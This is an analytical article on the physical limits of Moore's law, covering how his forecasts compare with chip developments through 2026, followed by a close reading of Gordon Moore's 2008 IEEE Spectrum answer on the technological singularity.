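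In 2003, Moore suspected that electrical noise would keep chip voltages from falling below about one volt, though he admitted that he had been wrong about many other supposed limits. Voltage mattered to him because lowering it was the industry's best way to reduce heat. Chips had gone from 12 volts to 5 and then lower.

The voltage limit ended Dennard scaling, the rule that power per unit of chip area stays constant as transistors shrink, provided their voltage falls in proportion. The rule is named after Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM. A circuit's switching power is CV²f, where C is capacitance (the charge stored per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency in cycles per second. An ideal shrink multiplies C and V by 0.7 and lets f rise by a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. Each transistor then uses 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43 = 0.49 times as much power. Twice as many transistors fit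 in the same area, so the power per unit of area stays the same.

If the voltage can't fall, the factor of 0.49 disappears and power per unit of area doubles with every generation, reaching 32 times its original level after five. Holding the clock frequency constant reduces the growth to a factor of 1.4 per generation, and designers can offset some of that by switching fewer transistors at once. Taur pointed out that Dennard scaling had been only approximate for years, because voltages had fallen more slowly than channel lengths even before channels reached 100 nm.

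Moore told Engineer Live that Intel's chief technology officer had extrapolated the trend in power and found that a chip would eventually give off more heat per unit of area than the surface of the sun. He said this was why the industry now emphasized chips with two or more cores, each a complete processor, so heavily. From the mid-2000s, manufacturers largely stopped raising clock frequencies and used the extra transistors to add cores.

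HotHardware's *Moore's Law is dead, says Gordon Moore* describes this change as the death of Moore's law. But the law predicts a doubling of the number of transistors, and doubling the number of cores roughly does that. Clock speed stalled in the mid-2000s, while the number of transistors kept growing. Taur wrote in 2002 of processors with tens of millions of transistors, and Imperial College London's course slides, *Advanced Computer Architecture*, list an Nvidia chip from 2023 with 80 billion.

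### Printing with light, and the speed of light

Light limits chips in two unrelated ways. One is that lithography struggles to print anything much smaller than the wavelength of the light it uses. The width of the smallest line is k<sub>1</sub>λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength, NA (the numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k<sub>1</sub> is a number engineers can lower with better materials and tighter control.

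Moore had twice expected the wavelength of light to stop progress. With visible light, he thought lines would get no narrower than about one micrometre (1,000 nm). When the industry moved to ultraviolet light, he thought 250 nm might be the limit. In 2003, engineers printed 50 nm lines, a quarter of the wavelength, by projecting a blurred, low-contrast image onto a light-sensitive coating that responded very sharply to small differences in brightness. Wavelength limits the printing equipment, not the transistor, so better equipment can overcome it.

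The speed of light is the other limit that Moore credited to Stephen Hawking. Light travels 10 centimetres in one cycle of a chip that runs at three billion cycles per second. Signals on a chip are slower, and thinner wires slow them further. According to Semiconductor Digest, the copper in a chip's wiring needs a barrier about 20 nm thick to keep it out of the silicon, and as the wires shrink, this more resistive layer takes up a larger share of their width. These delays limit how quickly distant parts of a chip can work together, but not how many transistors fit on it. Courtland quotes Moore as saying only that the velocity of light "limits performance". Smaller transistors help because signals between them have less distance to travel.

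### Ways round the limits

Moore described several ways to keep going, and each of them deals with a different limit.

The solution to the leaking oxide was a different insulator. The gate and the silicon below it form a capacitor, and the gate's control over the channel depends on the capacitance per unit area, which is proportional to the insulator's dielectric constant divided by its thickness. A material with a higher dielectric constant can therefore be thicker and still give the gate the same control. Moore's slides compare the 1.2 nm oxide with an experimental layer 3.0 nm thick that had 1.6 times the capacitance and less than a hundredth of the leakage. To have 1.6 times the capacitance at 2.5 times the thickness, the new material must have a dielectric constant about four times that of silicon dioxide.

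Nishi lists three difficulties with the change: electric charges trapped in the new materials, slower electrons in the channel and the need for a metal gate. That autumn, Intel (2003) nevertheless announced that it had identified a suitable material and might have it in processors by 2007. The new insulator postpones the limit. The experimental layer was electrically equivalent to 0.75 nm of oxide, a gain of little more than one generation over 1.2 nm. Further generations need an even thinner layer, and electrons eventually tunnel through that too.

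A gate that wraps round three sides of the channel reduces leakage between source and drain. Moore said the reduction would be dramatic. The drain has less influence on the channel, which can therefore be shorter before the transistor stops switching off properly. This design can't eliminate the leakage caused by heat, because at room temperature an ordinary transistor needs a change of at least 60 millivolts on the gate to reduce the current tenfold, however good its design. Taur's calculations allowed for about 80, so a better gate has some room for improvement but not much. The three-sided gate also does nothing about tunnelling from source to drain at 2 to 3 nm, so it again postpones the limit without removing it.

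When someone asked Moore after the speech whether these two changes would be enough to control power in chips with billions of transistors, he replied, "It's certainly not." He expected much of the saving to come from circuit design. In figures that Nishi showed for a 180 nm chip, the logic used only 15% of the power, while the signal wires used 46% and the clock used 36%. Taur suggested cutting power to idle parts of a chip and reserving fast, leaky transistors for the paths where speed matters most.

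For printing, Moore pointed to extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of about 15 nm. No lens material is transparent to it and even air absorbs it, so the machine has to use mirrors, each with about 88 layers, and work in a vacuum. If engineers could again print at a quarter of the wavelength, they would reach about 4 nm, close to the size at which Wong expected tunnelling to make any device difficult. Extreme ultraviolet light therefore comes close to removing the wavelength limit for silicon transistors, because tunnelling would become a limit at about the same size.

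A larger chip can hold more transistors without making each one smaller. But doubling the number every two years only by enlarging the chip would require 32 times the area after ten years, so a chip one centimetre across would grow to nearly six centimetres. Larger chips are also more likely to contain a defect, and signals take longer to cross them. Manufacturers can instead join several smaller chips, as AMD did in a 2023 product that has 146 billion transistors, according to Imperial College London. Larger chips postpone the end of Moore's law by a few doublings, but they do not change any limit on the transistor itself.

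### How small a switch could be

Theorists have also tried to calculate the smallest possible switch without assuming a particular transistor design. In *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling* (2003), Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues considered a switch that represents a bit by which side of an energy barrier an electron is on. They assumed that the computer uses as little energy as possible and that its operations are irreversible, meaning the inputs can't be recovered from the outputs.

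*Fundamental Limits to Moore's Law* (2015) works through a calculation of this kind in three steps:

- Thermodynamics sets the minimum energy for a bit at kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 0.017 electronvolts.
- Heisenberg's uncertainty principle relates an electron's energy to the smallest space that can confine it, ħ/√(2mE), where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, m is the electron's mass and E is the energy. The result is 1.5 nm.
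- The same principle sets the minimum switching time at ħ/E, or 0.04 trillionths of a second.

A square centimetre would hold about 47 trillion such switches. If they all switched at full speed, they would give off 3.7 million watts, about 600 times as much as the same area of the sun's surface. Heat would therefore limit such a chip long before the size of the switches did. The calculation leaves out tunnelling, which *Fundamental Limits to Moore's Law* later corrects for.

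The figure of 1.5 nm depends heavily on the assumption that a switch uses the least possible energy. *Power dissipation in spintronic devices* argues that kT ln 2 is enough only under special conditions, with a carefully timed sequence of steps. Ordinary switching needs at least kT ln(1/p), where p is the probability of an error. By that formula, a switch that used only kT ln 2 would be wrong half the time. An error rate of one in 10<sup>15</sup> takes about 50 times as much energy. With that much energy, the formula for size gives a width about seven times smaller, or 0.2 nm. So 1.5 nm is the size of the switch that uses the least energy under these assumptions. Designers could in principle go smaller if they accepted more heat, until they reached the size of atoms.

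Other critics questioned whether a switch has to work this way. In *Physical limits on binary logic switch scaling* (2004), Lent, Liu and Timler studied quantum-dot cellular automata, in which a cell stores a bit in the arrangement of its charges and no current flows between cells. They suggested that molecular versions could be smaller than 1.5 nm and work at room temperature, although the prototypes of the time worked only when extremely cold. In *Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata* (2006), Lent, Liu and Lu asked whether computing a bit requires a minimum amount of energy. In Bennett clocking, named after the physicist Charles Bennett, a circuit keeps its intermediate results and then undoes them in reverse order. Because it does not erase them, it avoids using the kT ln 2 of energy that erasing a bit requires.

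*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) adds that a switch could represent a bit by something other than charge, such as electron spin or magnetic flux. Such a switch would avoid the limit on charge-based switches, but it would not be the kind of transistor whose shrinking Moore was describing. Limits that do not depend on any particular device are much further away. Two estimates of these limits, based on fundamental physical constants, would let Moore's law continue for 150 and 600 years, but the paper dismisses both as too loose to constrain practical computers.

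## How Moore's forecasts compare with what happened

Before 2003, Moore usually expected physical limits to arrive earlier than they did. His later forecasts were more accurate, although several were right by one measure of progress and wrong by another.

### Limits that engineers passed

Moore once thought that chipmakers would never print lines narrower than one micrometre. According to Kanellos, the industry passed that size in 1986. Moore then settled on a quarter of a micrometre (250 nm) as the limit. In the 2005 interview *The first 40 years of Moore's Law*, he recalled that chipmakers had gone through one micrometre so fast that "it wasn't a barrier at all". By the time of the interview, they were preparing to make 65 nm chips.

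In 1995, Moore suggested another limit in a talk to SPIE, a society of optical engineers. *More on Moore*, a blog post from April 2005, quotes him as saying that he had "no faith" in extending his chart beyond 180 nm. He thought finer lines would need radiation that almost every material absorbs, and he saw no way for conventional optics to go further. He admitted that people had said the same about one micrometre, but he thought the materials would force a change of direction this time. Ten years later, 180 nm was an ordinary process and manufacturers were already producing 90 nm chips. Moore had correctly described the trouble with extreme ultraviolet light, but he expected the industry to need it sooner than it did. Engineers could still print much finer lines with ordinary ultraviolet light.

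Moore's least accurate forecast was for the thickness of the gate insulator, which by 2003 was about 80 times thinner than the 100 nm he had once thought was the minimum.

Moore told most of these stories himself, often to engineers who had proved him wrong, so he may have chosen the ones that flattered his audience. The 1995 talk is better evidence because it records what he expected at the time.

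He also made at least two mistakes in the other direction. In 1975, his data suggested that the doubling period should lengthen immediately. But he expected annual doubling to last another five years because he had seen laboratory memory chips based on charge-coupled devices, now better known as image sensors. Moore explained in 2003 that these memories suffered from random errors and never succeeded, so the slowdown came at once. Doubling every year for five years gives a factor of 32, while doubling every two years gives 5.7. His forecast was therefore nearly six times too high by 1980, although the growth rate he predicted after that was about right.

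Moore's other mistake was about speed. In the same 2003 speech, he showed that processor performance had been doubling about every 20 months and said there was "no sign of decelerating". According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, the performance of a single processor core grew by 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% a year from 2003 to 2011 and only 7% a year from 2011 to 2018. At those rates, performance doubles every 1.7, 3.3 and 10 years. The slowdown began around the time of the speech and was caused by the heat problem that Moore described a few minutes later in it.

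Moore tended to underestimate how small engineers could make chip components, but not how much faster the chips would run. It would therefore be wrong to correct his later forecasts by simply adding ten years to each.

### The decade after 2003

In February 2003, Moore said that another decade was "probably straightforward". He was right about transistor density. The 90 nm process was just entering production then, and Intel reached 22 nm in 2012, four generations later. That is one generation every two and a quarter years.

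Two of the workarounds he had previewed helped make this possible. TechCentral.ie's *Moore gives his law 10-15 years* (2007) reports that Intel had started using hafnium in its 45 nm transistors by September 2007, so the new gate insulator arrived in the year Intel had aimed for. The transistor with a gate on three sides followed at 22 nm in 2012.

Moore's most precise forecast was that conventional transistors would keep shrinking for ten more years, plus or minus two, and that transistors with a three-sided gate would probably replace them. Intel adopted that design after nine years. This is his best result, but he had unusually good information, because the design came from Intel's own laboratories and he was largely describing a plan that the company then carried out.

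Kanellos reported in 2003 that equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography would start to reach the market in 2007, but manufacturers did not use it for volume production until the end of the 2010s. Density kept improving in the meantime because engineers found ways to print fine patterns in several passes with the older light sources. Moore had called the switch to extreme ultraviolet "a tough transition" and gave no date for it in his speech.

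### How quickly the number of transistors doubled

In March 2005, Moore told reporters that doubling might slow to once every three or four years. Others made similar forecasts. Kurzweil Library's *FAQ* (2005) summarizes an article that forecast a three-year cycle in the following decade, and the encyclopedia entry *Moore's law* notes that the industry's 2010 roadmap predicted a three-year cycle after 2013.

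To test this, take a quantity that grows from N<sub>1</sub> to N<sub>2</sub> in t years. Its doubling time is

T = t × ln 2 / ln(N<sub>2</sub>/N<sub>1</sub>).

*Forty Years of Moore's Law*, a 2005 post by kjh1 on the technology site Slashdot, gives 1.7 billion transistors for Intel's Itanium server processor, then the latest model. Imperial College London's course slides list a 2023 Nvidia chip with 80 billion. The count grew by a factor of 47 in 18 years, so the doubling time is T = 18 × 0.693 / 3.85, or 3.2 years.

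Extending the comparison to 2025 would change little. If a single chip held 100 billion transistors by then, the doubling time since the Itanium would be 3.4 years. Doubling every two years would have required a chip with 1.7 trillion transistors in 2025, far more than any chip of ordinary size holds.

The table compares this result with three others for the same 18 years. The calculation per square millimetre assumes that the Itanium covered about 600 square millimetres and the Nvidia chip about 800.

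| Comparison, 2005 to 2023 | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Itanium to Nvidia chip, transistors per chip | 47-fold | 3.2 years |
| Itanium to Nvidia chip, transistors per square millimetre | 35-fold | 3.5 years |
| Itanium to AMD product made of several chips (146 billion) | 86-fold | 2.8 years |
| Ordinary processor of 2005 (300 million) to Nvidia chip | 267-fold | 2.2 years |

The number of transistors on a chip is the density multiplied by the area, so it grows faster than the density when chips get larger. Here the area grew by a third. The difference is greater over longer periods. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* compares an Intel 8080 processor of the mid-1970s, which measured 20 square millimetres, with Apple's M1 Max, which measures 425. That increase in area alone accounts for more than four doublings of the transistor count. Chips can't keep growing like this, because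 a standard lithography machine prints only a little over 800 square millimetres at a time.

Manufacturers get round this by joining several chips in one package, which makes progress look faster than it is. Two identical chips in a package have twice as many transistors as one, but they also use twice as much silicon, and neither the density nor the cost per transistor has improved. The next doubling would take four chips and the one after that eight. (Companies that train AI systems take this much further by connecting thousands of packages.)

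The last row of the table is the least fair comparison because it begins with an ordinary chip and ends with an exceptional one, whereas the Itanium and the Nvidia chip were both among the largest of their day. The full news report of Moore's March 2005 meeting with reporters, reproduced on a student's blog, put processors of the time at hundreds of millions of transistors, and 300 million is one figure in that range.

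The doubling time for single large chips was within the range Moore mentioned. If the reporter's summary is accurate, he said only that progress "may" slow. The average also doesn't show when the slowdown took place.

There is some evidence that the slowdown came late or was slight. The Chip Letter quotes Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-term statistics, as finding that the number of transistors on processors grew at a constant rate from 1970 to 2020. However, its chart has a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling takes up the same height, and doubling every two years for fifty years makes 25 doublings. The Nvidia chip has about a tenth of the transistors it would have had if the Itanium trend had continued to 2023, a shortfall of only about three doublings. A reader could easily miss a gap of that size on the chart.

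### What a 2 nm chip measures

In April 2005, Moore expected a fundamental limit within 10 to 20 years, by which time chips would have "transistor budgets in the billions". The Itanium already had 1.7 billion transistors, so the transistor count was hardly a forecast. By 2023, the largest chips had tens of billions.

The first part is harder to grade. Electronics For You's *Apple A20 Pro Brings 2nm Process Technology To Phones* points out that "2 nm" is the label of a generation and does not measure any part of the transistor. Transistors may therefore be wider than the few atoms that the names of recent processes suggest. TechSpot's *TSMC 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production* reports that TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for Apple and Nvidia, began volume production of its N2 process in the fourth quarter of 2025. By July 2026, according to TechInsights' *Intel 18A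 vs Samsung SF2 vs TSMC N2* (2026), N2 was in high-volume production and Intel was manufacturing on a competing process, 18A, named for 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nm. Apple announced a phone processor made on a 2 nm process in September 2026.

The gate pitch, the distance from one transistor's gate to the next, is a better measure. Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* lists a gate pitch of 54 or 60 nm for the Intel 7 process and 50 nm for the next three, Intel 4, Intel 3 and 18A. Intel has kept 50 nm for 18A-P, an improved version of 18A. The gate pitch on 18A is therefore nearly 28 times the 1.8 nm that the name suggests. If each generation had still shrunk lengths to 0.7 of the previous value, a 54 nm pitch would have fallen to 19 nm after three generations.

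A gate pitch of 50 nm is more than 90 times the spacing at which silicon's crystal pattern repeats, so it is still far larger than an atom. But the pitch has to leave room for the gate, a metal contact and the insulation between them, and a shorter gate leaks more current. These practical limits had largely stopped Intel's gate pitch from shrinking well before the size of atoms would have.

Intel claims that 18A packs transistors about 30% more densely than its predecessor. One source of the gain is backside power delivery, which moves the power wires to the underside of the chip and leaves more room for signal wires on top. The gain didn't come from finer lines, since the gate pitch is the same and, in Tom's Hardware's figures, the pitch of the lowest wiring layer rose slightly, from 30 to 32 nm. Backside power delivery is a late example of the cleverness that Moore thought in 1975 was running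 out.

TSMC is harder to assess because it publishes less. Jones (2025) complains in *IEDM 2025*, an analysis for TechInsights, that TSMC's conference paper on N2 gave neither the pitches nor the size of a memory cell, the small circuit that stores one bit. The paper did include a graph of memory density. TSMC's 7 nm process fitted 25 million bits into a square millimetre, and SemiWiki gives about 38 million for N2. Density therefore rose 52% over three named generations (5, 3 and 2 nm), which would once have brought an eightfold increase.

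Some of this improvement may not have come from smaller cells. Jones multiplies the 25 million bits by the area of a 7 nm cell, 0.027 square micrometres, and finds that the cells fill only 67.5% of the space. Supporting circuitry fills the rest, and its share varies between processes. Tom's Hardware gives a cell area of about 0.021 square micrometres for both TSMC's 5 nm process and N3E, a version of its 3 nm process, and about 0.0175 for N2. If those figures are right, the cell did not shrink between 5 nm and N3E, then shrank by 17% between N3E and N2.

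### Limits, but no wall

TechCentral.ie quotes Moore repeating his warning in September 2007: "In another decade, decade and half, we will hit something that is fundamental." That put the limit between 2017 and 2022. TSMC introduced its 3 nm technology in late 2022, and the memory cell on N3E was no smaller than before. But N2 then improved density again, so the industry had not reached a fundamental limit on shrinking.

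His April 2005 forecast fared similarly. The gate pitch and the memory cell both became very difficult to shrink between 2015 and 2025. Moore was right, at least ten years ahead, if he meant that shrinking would become slow and expensive by then, but wrong if he meant that it would stop. The cause was also more complicated than the size of atoms, the reason he usually gave in public.

In 2003, he had instead described the end as a set of difficulties that would "degrade rather gracefully" without "an abrupt wall". This forecast is easier to satisfy because it has no date, but it fits the record better than either of the dated ones. A full generation used to double transistor density. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*, TSMC's N2 process is 1.15 times as dense as N3E for a typical mixture of logic, memory and analogue circuits, and up to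 1.2 times as dense for logic alone. A16, the next process, which TSMC planned to start producing in the second half of 2026, adds another 7 to 10%.

If density rises 15% per generation, it takes five generations to double. If generations are three years apart, as the dates of late 2022 and late 2025 suggest, density doubles every 15 years. N3E came later than the first 3 nm process, so the true interval is shorter, but even a two-year interval would give a doubling time of ten years, compared with four years in Moore's 2005 worst case.

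Chipmakers hope to recover some of the lost pace by stacking transistors on top of each other. SemiWiki reports that Intel has demonstrated a working stacked circuit with a gate pitch of 45 nm, only a tenth less than in its current products, so the extra density would come from the second layer. In 2020 Paolo Gargini, who chairs the industry's international roadmap, proposed that companies stop naming processes after a length and instead state the gate pitch, the wiring pitch and the number of layers of transistors. The Chip Letter explains that a "5 nm" chip would then be called G48M36T1, with gates 48 nm apart, wires 36 nm apart and one layer of transistors.

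### Cost per transistor

Moore's original argument was about cost, so a denser process continues his law in the 1965 sense only if it also makes each transistor cheaper. Reports before N2's launch put the price of a wafer at $30,000. Jones estimated that TSMC charged large customers less than $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer, so $30,000 would be an increase of more than 50%. With a density gain of 1.15 times, each transistor would cost at least 30% more (1.5 / 1.15 ≈ 1.3).

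Jones doubted the $30,000 figure and expected the usual price to be lower. But if a 3 nm wafer costs $20,000, the price per transistor rises unless an N2 wafer costs $23,000 or less. Jones thought the 3 nm price was thousands of dollars below $20,000, which would lower the N2 limit too.

This calculation assumes that both processes yield the same share of working chips. TSMC reported that on average more than 80% of its N2 test memories worked, which is excellent for that stage of development. TechInsights put the yield of Samsung's 2 nm process at 50 to 60% in July 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the chips may differ in size. Still, a manufacturer that discards nearly half its chips spends almost twice as much on each chip it can sell, which is the effect Moore described in 1965.

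### Whether the law has ended

In September 2022, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said Moore's law was dead, and Pat Gelsinger, then the chief executive of Intel, said it was "alive and well". They were using different definitions, so they could both be right. Huang was defending the prices of new graphics cards and meant that chips no longer got cheaper with each generation. Gelsinger was counting the transistors in a package, which Intel aimed to increase to a trillion by 2030.

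Each man also had a commercial reason to say what he did. A company that charges more for its new products benefits if customers believe that prices will no longer fall, while a company that sells manufacturing needs customers to believe that the next process is worth waiting for. Technical presentations should be read with some care for the same reason. Jones measured the bars on a graph that TSMC showed at its N2 talk and found a 55% gain in power efficiency over the previous generation, although TSMC had announced 30%. The graph did not appear in the final version of the paper.

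Brooks, who does not make chips, defines Moore's law as the doubling of components through shrinking, and argues that it is over for silicon wafers after fifty years. He compares a digital circuit to someone who only has to tell whether there is a pile of sand on a table. The pile can be halved repeatedly and still do its job, until only a single grain is left. The comparison explains why shrinking worked for so long, but it makes the end sound more sudden than it has been, since the gates on a 2 nm-class chip are still 50 nm apart.

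The Chip Letter uses the definition closest to Moore's own, the number of components on a chip at which the cost per component is lowest. It criticizes The Economist, which had called the law "at once dead and alive", for discussing new kinds of transistor without mentioning cost. By this definition, the law could end while density is still rising, if nobody can make the denser transistors more cheaply.

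The industry's plans are more informative than its executives' slogans because companies commit money to them. According to Knowledge (XXG), the international roadmap no longer organizes research around Moore's law. It now follows a strategy called More than Moore, in which the needs of applications such as smartphones and data centres determine what chipmakers develop. The roadmap still includes denser chips, but it is no longer based on density doubling on schedule.

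In his last forecast, in 2015, Moore said the law would die in the next decade or so. If the law means his 1975 version, a doubling every two years, he was right that it would die when one counts transistors per chip or per square millimetre, and it may even have died early. When one counts transistors per package, he has been too pessimistic so far. Whether the law has died when measured by cost depends on what TSMC's customers actually pay for an N2 wafer, which neither TSMC nor its customers normally make public.

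## What Moore told IEEE Spectrum about the singularity in 2008

In June 2008, IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, published a special report on the singularity. One page carried short answers from ten well-known scientists and technologists, including Moore, who had won the institute's Medal of Honor that year. In about 90 words, he called himself a sceptic, said he did not know why he felt that way, and then gave a reason unrelated to chips.

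### The special report

*Waiting for the Rapture*, IEEE Spectrum's introduction to the report, was openly sceptical. In it, the editor Glenn Zorpette wrote that people had called the singularity "the rapture of the geeks" and that the emperor wasn't wearing anything. His main target was the belief that people alive today will upload their minds into computers to escape death. He found it suspicious that the believers had picked a date soon enough for them to benefit. But he did not doubt that a machine could be conscious. He saw the brain as a powerful and odd kind of computer, and thought that re-creating its functions was "a matter of time", perhaps several centuries.

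Zorpette wrote that all but a few of the authors he invited had not publicly accepted or rejected the idea. Nanowerk's May 2008 notice, *The singularity*, lists most of their articles. The economist Robin Hanson wrote about people losing their jobs to machines that were only as intelligent as humans, if those machines became cheap enough. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi thought that conscious machines would eventually exist and proposed a way to test for them.

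Zorpette and Horgan's *The Singularity* (2008), a copy of the report that Andy Ross abridged for his website, includes several of the report's articles and all ten of the short answers. Vinge, whose contribution closed the issue, stood by his prediction that the singularity would happen by 2030 unless some catastrophe prevented it. Brooks, the roboticist, expected machines to become more intelligent generation by generation. He thought the singularity would be "a period, not an event", and strongly suspected that truly intelligent machines would not arrive before 2030.

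Two contributors disagreed about whether exponential trends are a good guide to the future. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann called the story of the singularity "sweeping, dramatic, simple—and wrong". According to Nanowerk's summary, he objected that the argument rests on baseless extrapolation. Vinge agreed that anyone who uses trends for outright forecasting is asking for embarrassment. But he thought Moore's law could continue for some time if people kept wanting better hardware, and that they would as long as programmers found ways to use it.

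Nordmann made the attack on extrapolation in this issue. Readers could easily attribute it to Moore, because he also gave a sceptical answer in the same issue.

### Ten hand-picked respondents

*The Singularity* (2008), a 30 May post on a blog about biology in science fiction, reports that the magazine asked the ten whether they thought a singularity or machine consciousness would occur. According to the post, only three expected a singularity within 70 years (by 2078). The table combines this count with the views in Ross's copy.

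| Respondent | Known for | View of a singularity | Expected it within 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas Hofstadter | Computer models of thought | Possible someday, but doubtful for a couple of centuries | No |
| Jeff Hawkins | Founding Palm Computing and Numenta | Will never happen, if it means runaway growth in intelligence | No |
| John Casti | Simulations of human systems | On a sound footing, with only the timing in question | Yes |
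| T. J. Rodgers | Founding Cypress Semiconductor | Does not believe in it | No |
| Eric Hahn | Software companies; Netscape | Hopes the new intelligence won't run Windows | Yes |
| Gordon Bell | Designing minicomputers | Basically supports the idea | No |
| Steven Pinker | Psychology of language | Sees no reason to believe in it | No |
| Gordon Moore | Co-founding Intel | Sceptical, "at least for a long time" | No |
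| Jim Fruchterman | Founding Benetech, a social enterprise | Plausible | Yes |
| Esther Dyson | Technology commentary and investment | Interested in one that comes from biology | No |

Seven of the ten answers were against an early singularity and three were in favour, but ten people are too few to show what experts in general thought. Even if the magazine had drawn them at random from a large group of experts, this result would be consistent with support from anywhere between about 7% and 65% of the group, at 95% confidence. They were not a random sample either. Zorpette explains in his introduction how he chose who would write the articles, but he gives no method for choosing these ten. Six of them were best known as company founders or investors, and few were researchers in artificial intelligence.

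Three respondents expected a singularity within 70 years. Bell supported the idea but did not expect it so soon, and Dyson was interested in a biological version. If Bell and Dyson count as favourable, the respondents on the page were evenly split.

The respondents also disagreed on what a singularity is. Hawkins took it to mean intelligent machines designing other intelligent machines, so that intelligence increases exponentially. Bell defined it as the point when computers know everything people know and solve problems better than people do. For Casti, it was the end of human supremacy on Earth, after which people and machines would go their separate ways. Fruchterman's definition required only a major shift in the rate at which technology changes. Someone could consistently expect Fruchterman's singularity but not Hawkins's, so a "yes" from Fruchterman and a "no" from Hawkins don't necessarily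 conflict.

The magazine repeated the exercise in its June 2017 issue, with similar results. According to Crowder (2017) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, it asked another group of technologists and "visionaries" about artificial brains. One expected computers to match the human brain by 2029, and another thought it might take many hundreds of years. These answers show that prominent people disagree, but not how many experts hold each view.

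The 2008 issue also included a chart called "Who's Who in the Singularity", which sorted well-known people by their opinions. Nanowerk describes it as a scorecard of "true believers, atheists, and agnostics". The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that the chart misrepresented him. It marked him in green, the colour for true believers who thought the singularity would happen within 30 years, but also correctly quoted him as giving less than a 50% probability to superintelligence by 2033. He added that he did not hold the view the chart presented as his central argument, that people would one day regret not having brought the singularity about sooner.

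The colour and the quotation can technically both be right, because Bostrom might have thought that the probability would pass 50% in the last five of the 30 years, which ran until 2038. But he had stated a probability, and the chart presented it as a belief. Any chart that sorts people into a few groups loses information in this way, so a label from this issue is poor evidence of a person's opinion unless their own words support it.

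### The text of Moore's answer

The original page listed some fixed fields for each respondent, such as when the singularity would occur, followed by a quotation. Ross kept the quotations and left out the fields. Hahn says in his quotation that machine intelligence is one of the most exciting problems left in computer science, but that improving the health and education of existing people would do more good. Neither his quotation nor Fruchterman's includes a date. The May 2008 blogger probably learned from the fields that both men expected a singularity within 70 years.

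Moore's field therefore can't have held a date before 2078. It may have held a later date, "never" or a refusal to guess, but his quotation alone doesn't show which.

Ross also shortened what he copied, without marking the cuts. Zorpette's introduction, as IEEE Spectrum published it, describes the brain as "nothing more, and nothing less, than a very powerful and very odd computer", which Ross reduced to "a computer". He cut the short answers too. His copy of Hawkins's answer omits a remark, which other writers have quoted from the original page, that there are limits to "how big and fast computers can run".

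Moore's answer may have lost something in the same way, although each sentence follows from the one before and there is no obvious gap. The sentences Ross preserved are probably close to what the magazine printed. The copy is less reliable as evidence of what Moore left out, which weakens any argument based on his silence about a subject.

### Moore's answer, clause by clause

Moore began with "I am a skeptic." His surviving words express doubt about the singularity, but not certainty that it won't happen. Hawkins was more definite, saying of his own version of the singularity that "it will never happen".

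He then said that he did not believe "this kind of thing" was "likely to happen, at least for a long time". This wording leaves open the possibility of a singularity. Moore did not say how long "a long time" was or what he expected after it. He was not among the three who expected a singularity by 2078, so he may have been thinking of at least 70 years, though he might also have declined to name a date.

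It is harder to know what Moore meant by "this kind of thing", because the magazine's exact question is missing from Ross's copy and the respondents used several definitions of the singularity. His reasons suggest that he meant machines that equal or surpass human beings as a whole, rather than a sudden change in the pace of technology.

Moore then said, "And I don't know why I feel that way." None of the other nine admitted anything similar. He was reporting an impression, and he offered his reasons only after saying he could not account for it. Those reasons may be the real cause of his doubt, or they may be what came to mind when he tried to explain it. The admission makes his answer more candid, but readers should be careful about presenting his reasons as a worked-out argument.

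Moore said that human development involved a lot more than intellectual capability, since people can also manipulate their fingers and other parts of their bodies. He did not see how machines would "overcome that overall gap" and reach the same level of complexity. The word "overall" suggests that he was comparing a machine with the whole product of evolution, in which hands and brain developed together.

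Brooks also brought up hands in the issue. As Zorpette and Horgan report, he listed four abilities that a machine with true general intelligence would need: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought achieving them all might take 10 years or 100. Brooks treated dexterity as one of several hard engineering problems, whereas Moore could not see how machines would close the gap with humans at all.

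Moore ended by saying that the gap would remain "even if we get them so they're intellectually more capable than humans". He may not have expected machines to become so capable, but he was willing to allow it for the sake of argument, and his stated reason for doubt would still apply if it happened. This is a large concession, because Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is only about intellectual ability.

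Moore does not mention Moore's law in the quoted answer. He did not say that transistors would stop shrinking before computers became powerful enough, or that a singularity would need more computing power than chips could supply. He could conceivably have said something like this and Ross or the magazine cut it, but the reason he gave does not depend on it. The gap he described would remain even if machines were cleverer than people, so it can't be a shortage of computing power.

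Later accounts tended to overstate how firm Moore's answer was. According to *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a Stanford University student project, Moore argued that a singularity was unlikely "ever" to occur, but in the quotation he says only "a long time". The students may have relied on his entry in the page's fixed fields, so "ever" could be accurate. From the quotation alone, though, "dismissal" is too strong a word, because Moore admits he doesn't know the grounds for his view and leaves the distant future open.

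### How his answer compares with the others

Hofstadter's answer is the closest to Moore's. Like Moore, he thought a singularity might happen one day but saw complexity as the obstacle, saying that life and intelligence were far more complex than believers in the singularity seemed to think. He was more specific than Moore about timing, doubting that it would happen in the next couple of centuries. If it did happen, he said, humans would no longer be the highest form of sentient being on Earth.

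Rodgers, who ran a chip company as Moore had, was blunter. He compared singularities to extraterrestrial life, arguing that "we would have seen it by now". This is a reasonable objection to Good, who thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist by the end of the twentieth century, but not to Vinge, whose deadline was still 22 years away. Rodgers expected people to become freer, better educated and smarter at an exponential rate, but without a singularity.

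Hawkins was surer than Moore that there would be no singularity, but he was also more confident about machines. He expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, possibly quickly. He argued, however, that exponential growth requires the exponential consumption of matter, energy and time, which always have limits, and he applied this principle to intelligence. Moore had warned chip engineers in 2003 that no physical quantity can keep growing exponentially, but he did not apply the principle to intelligence in his answer.

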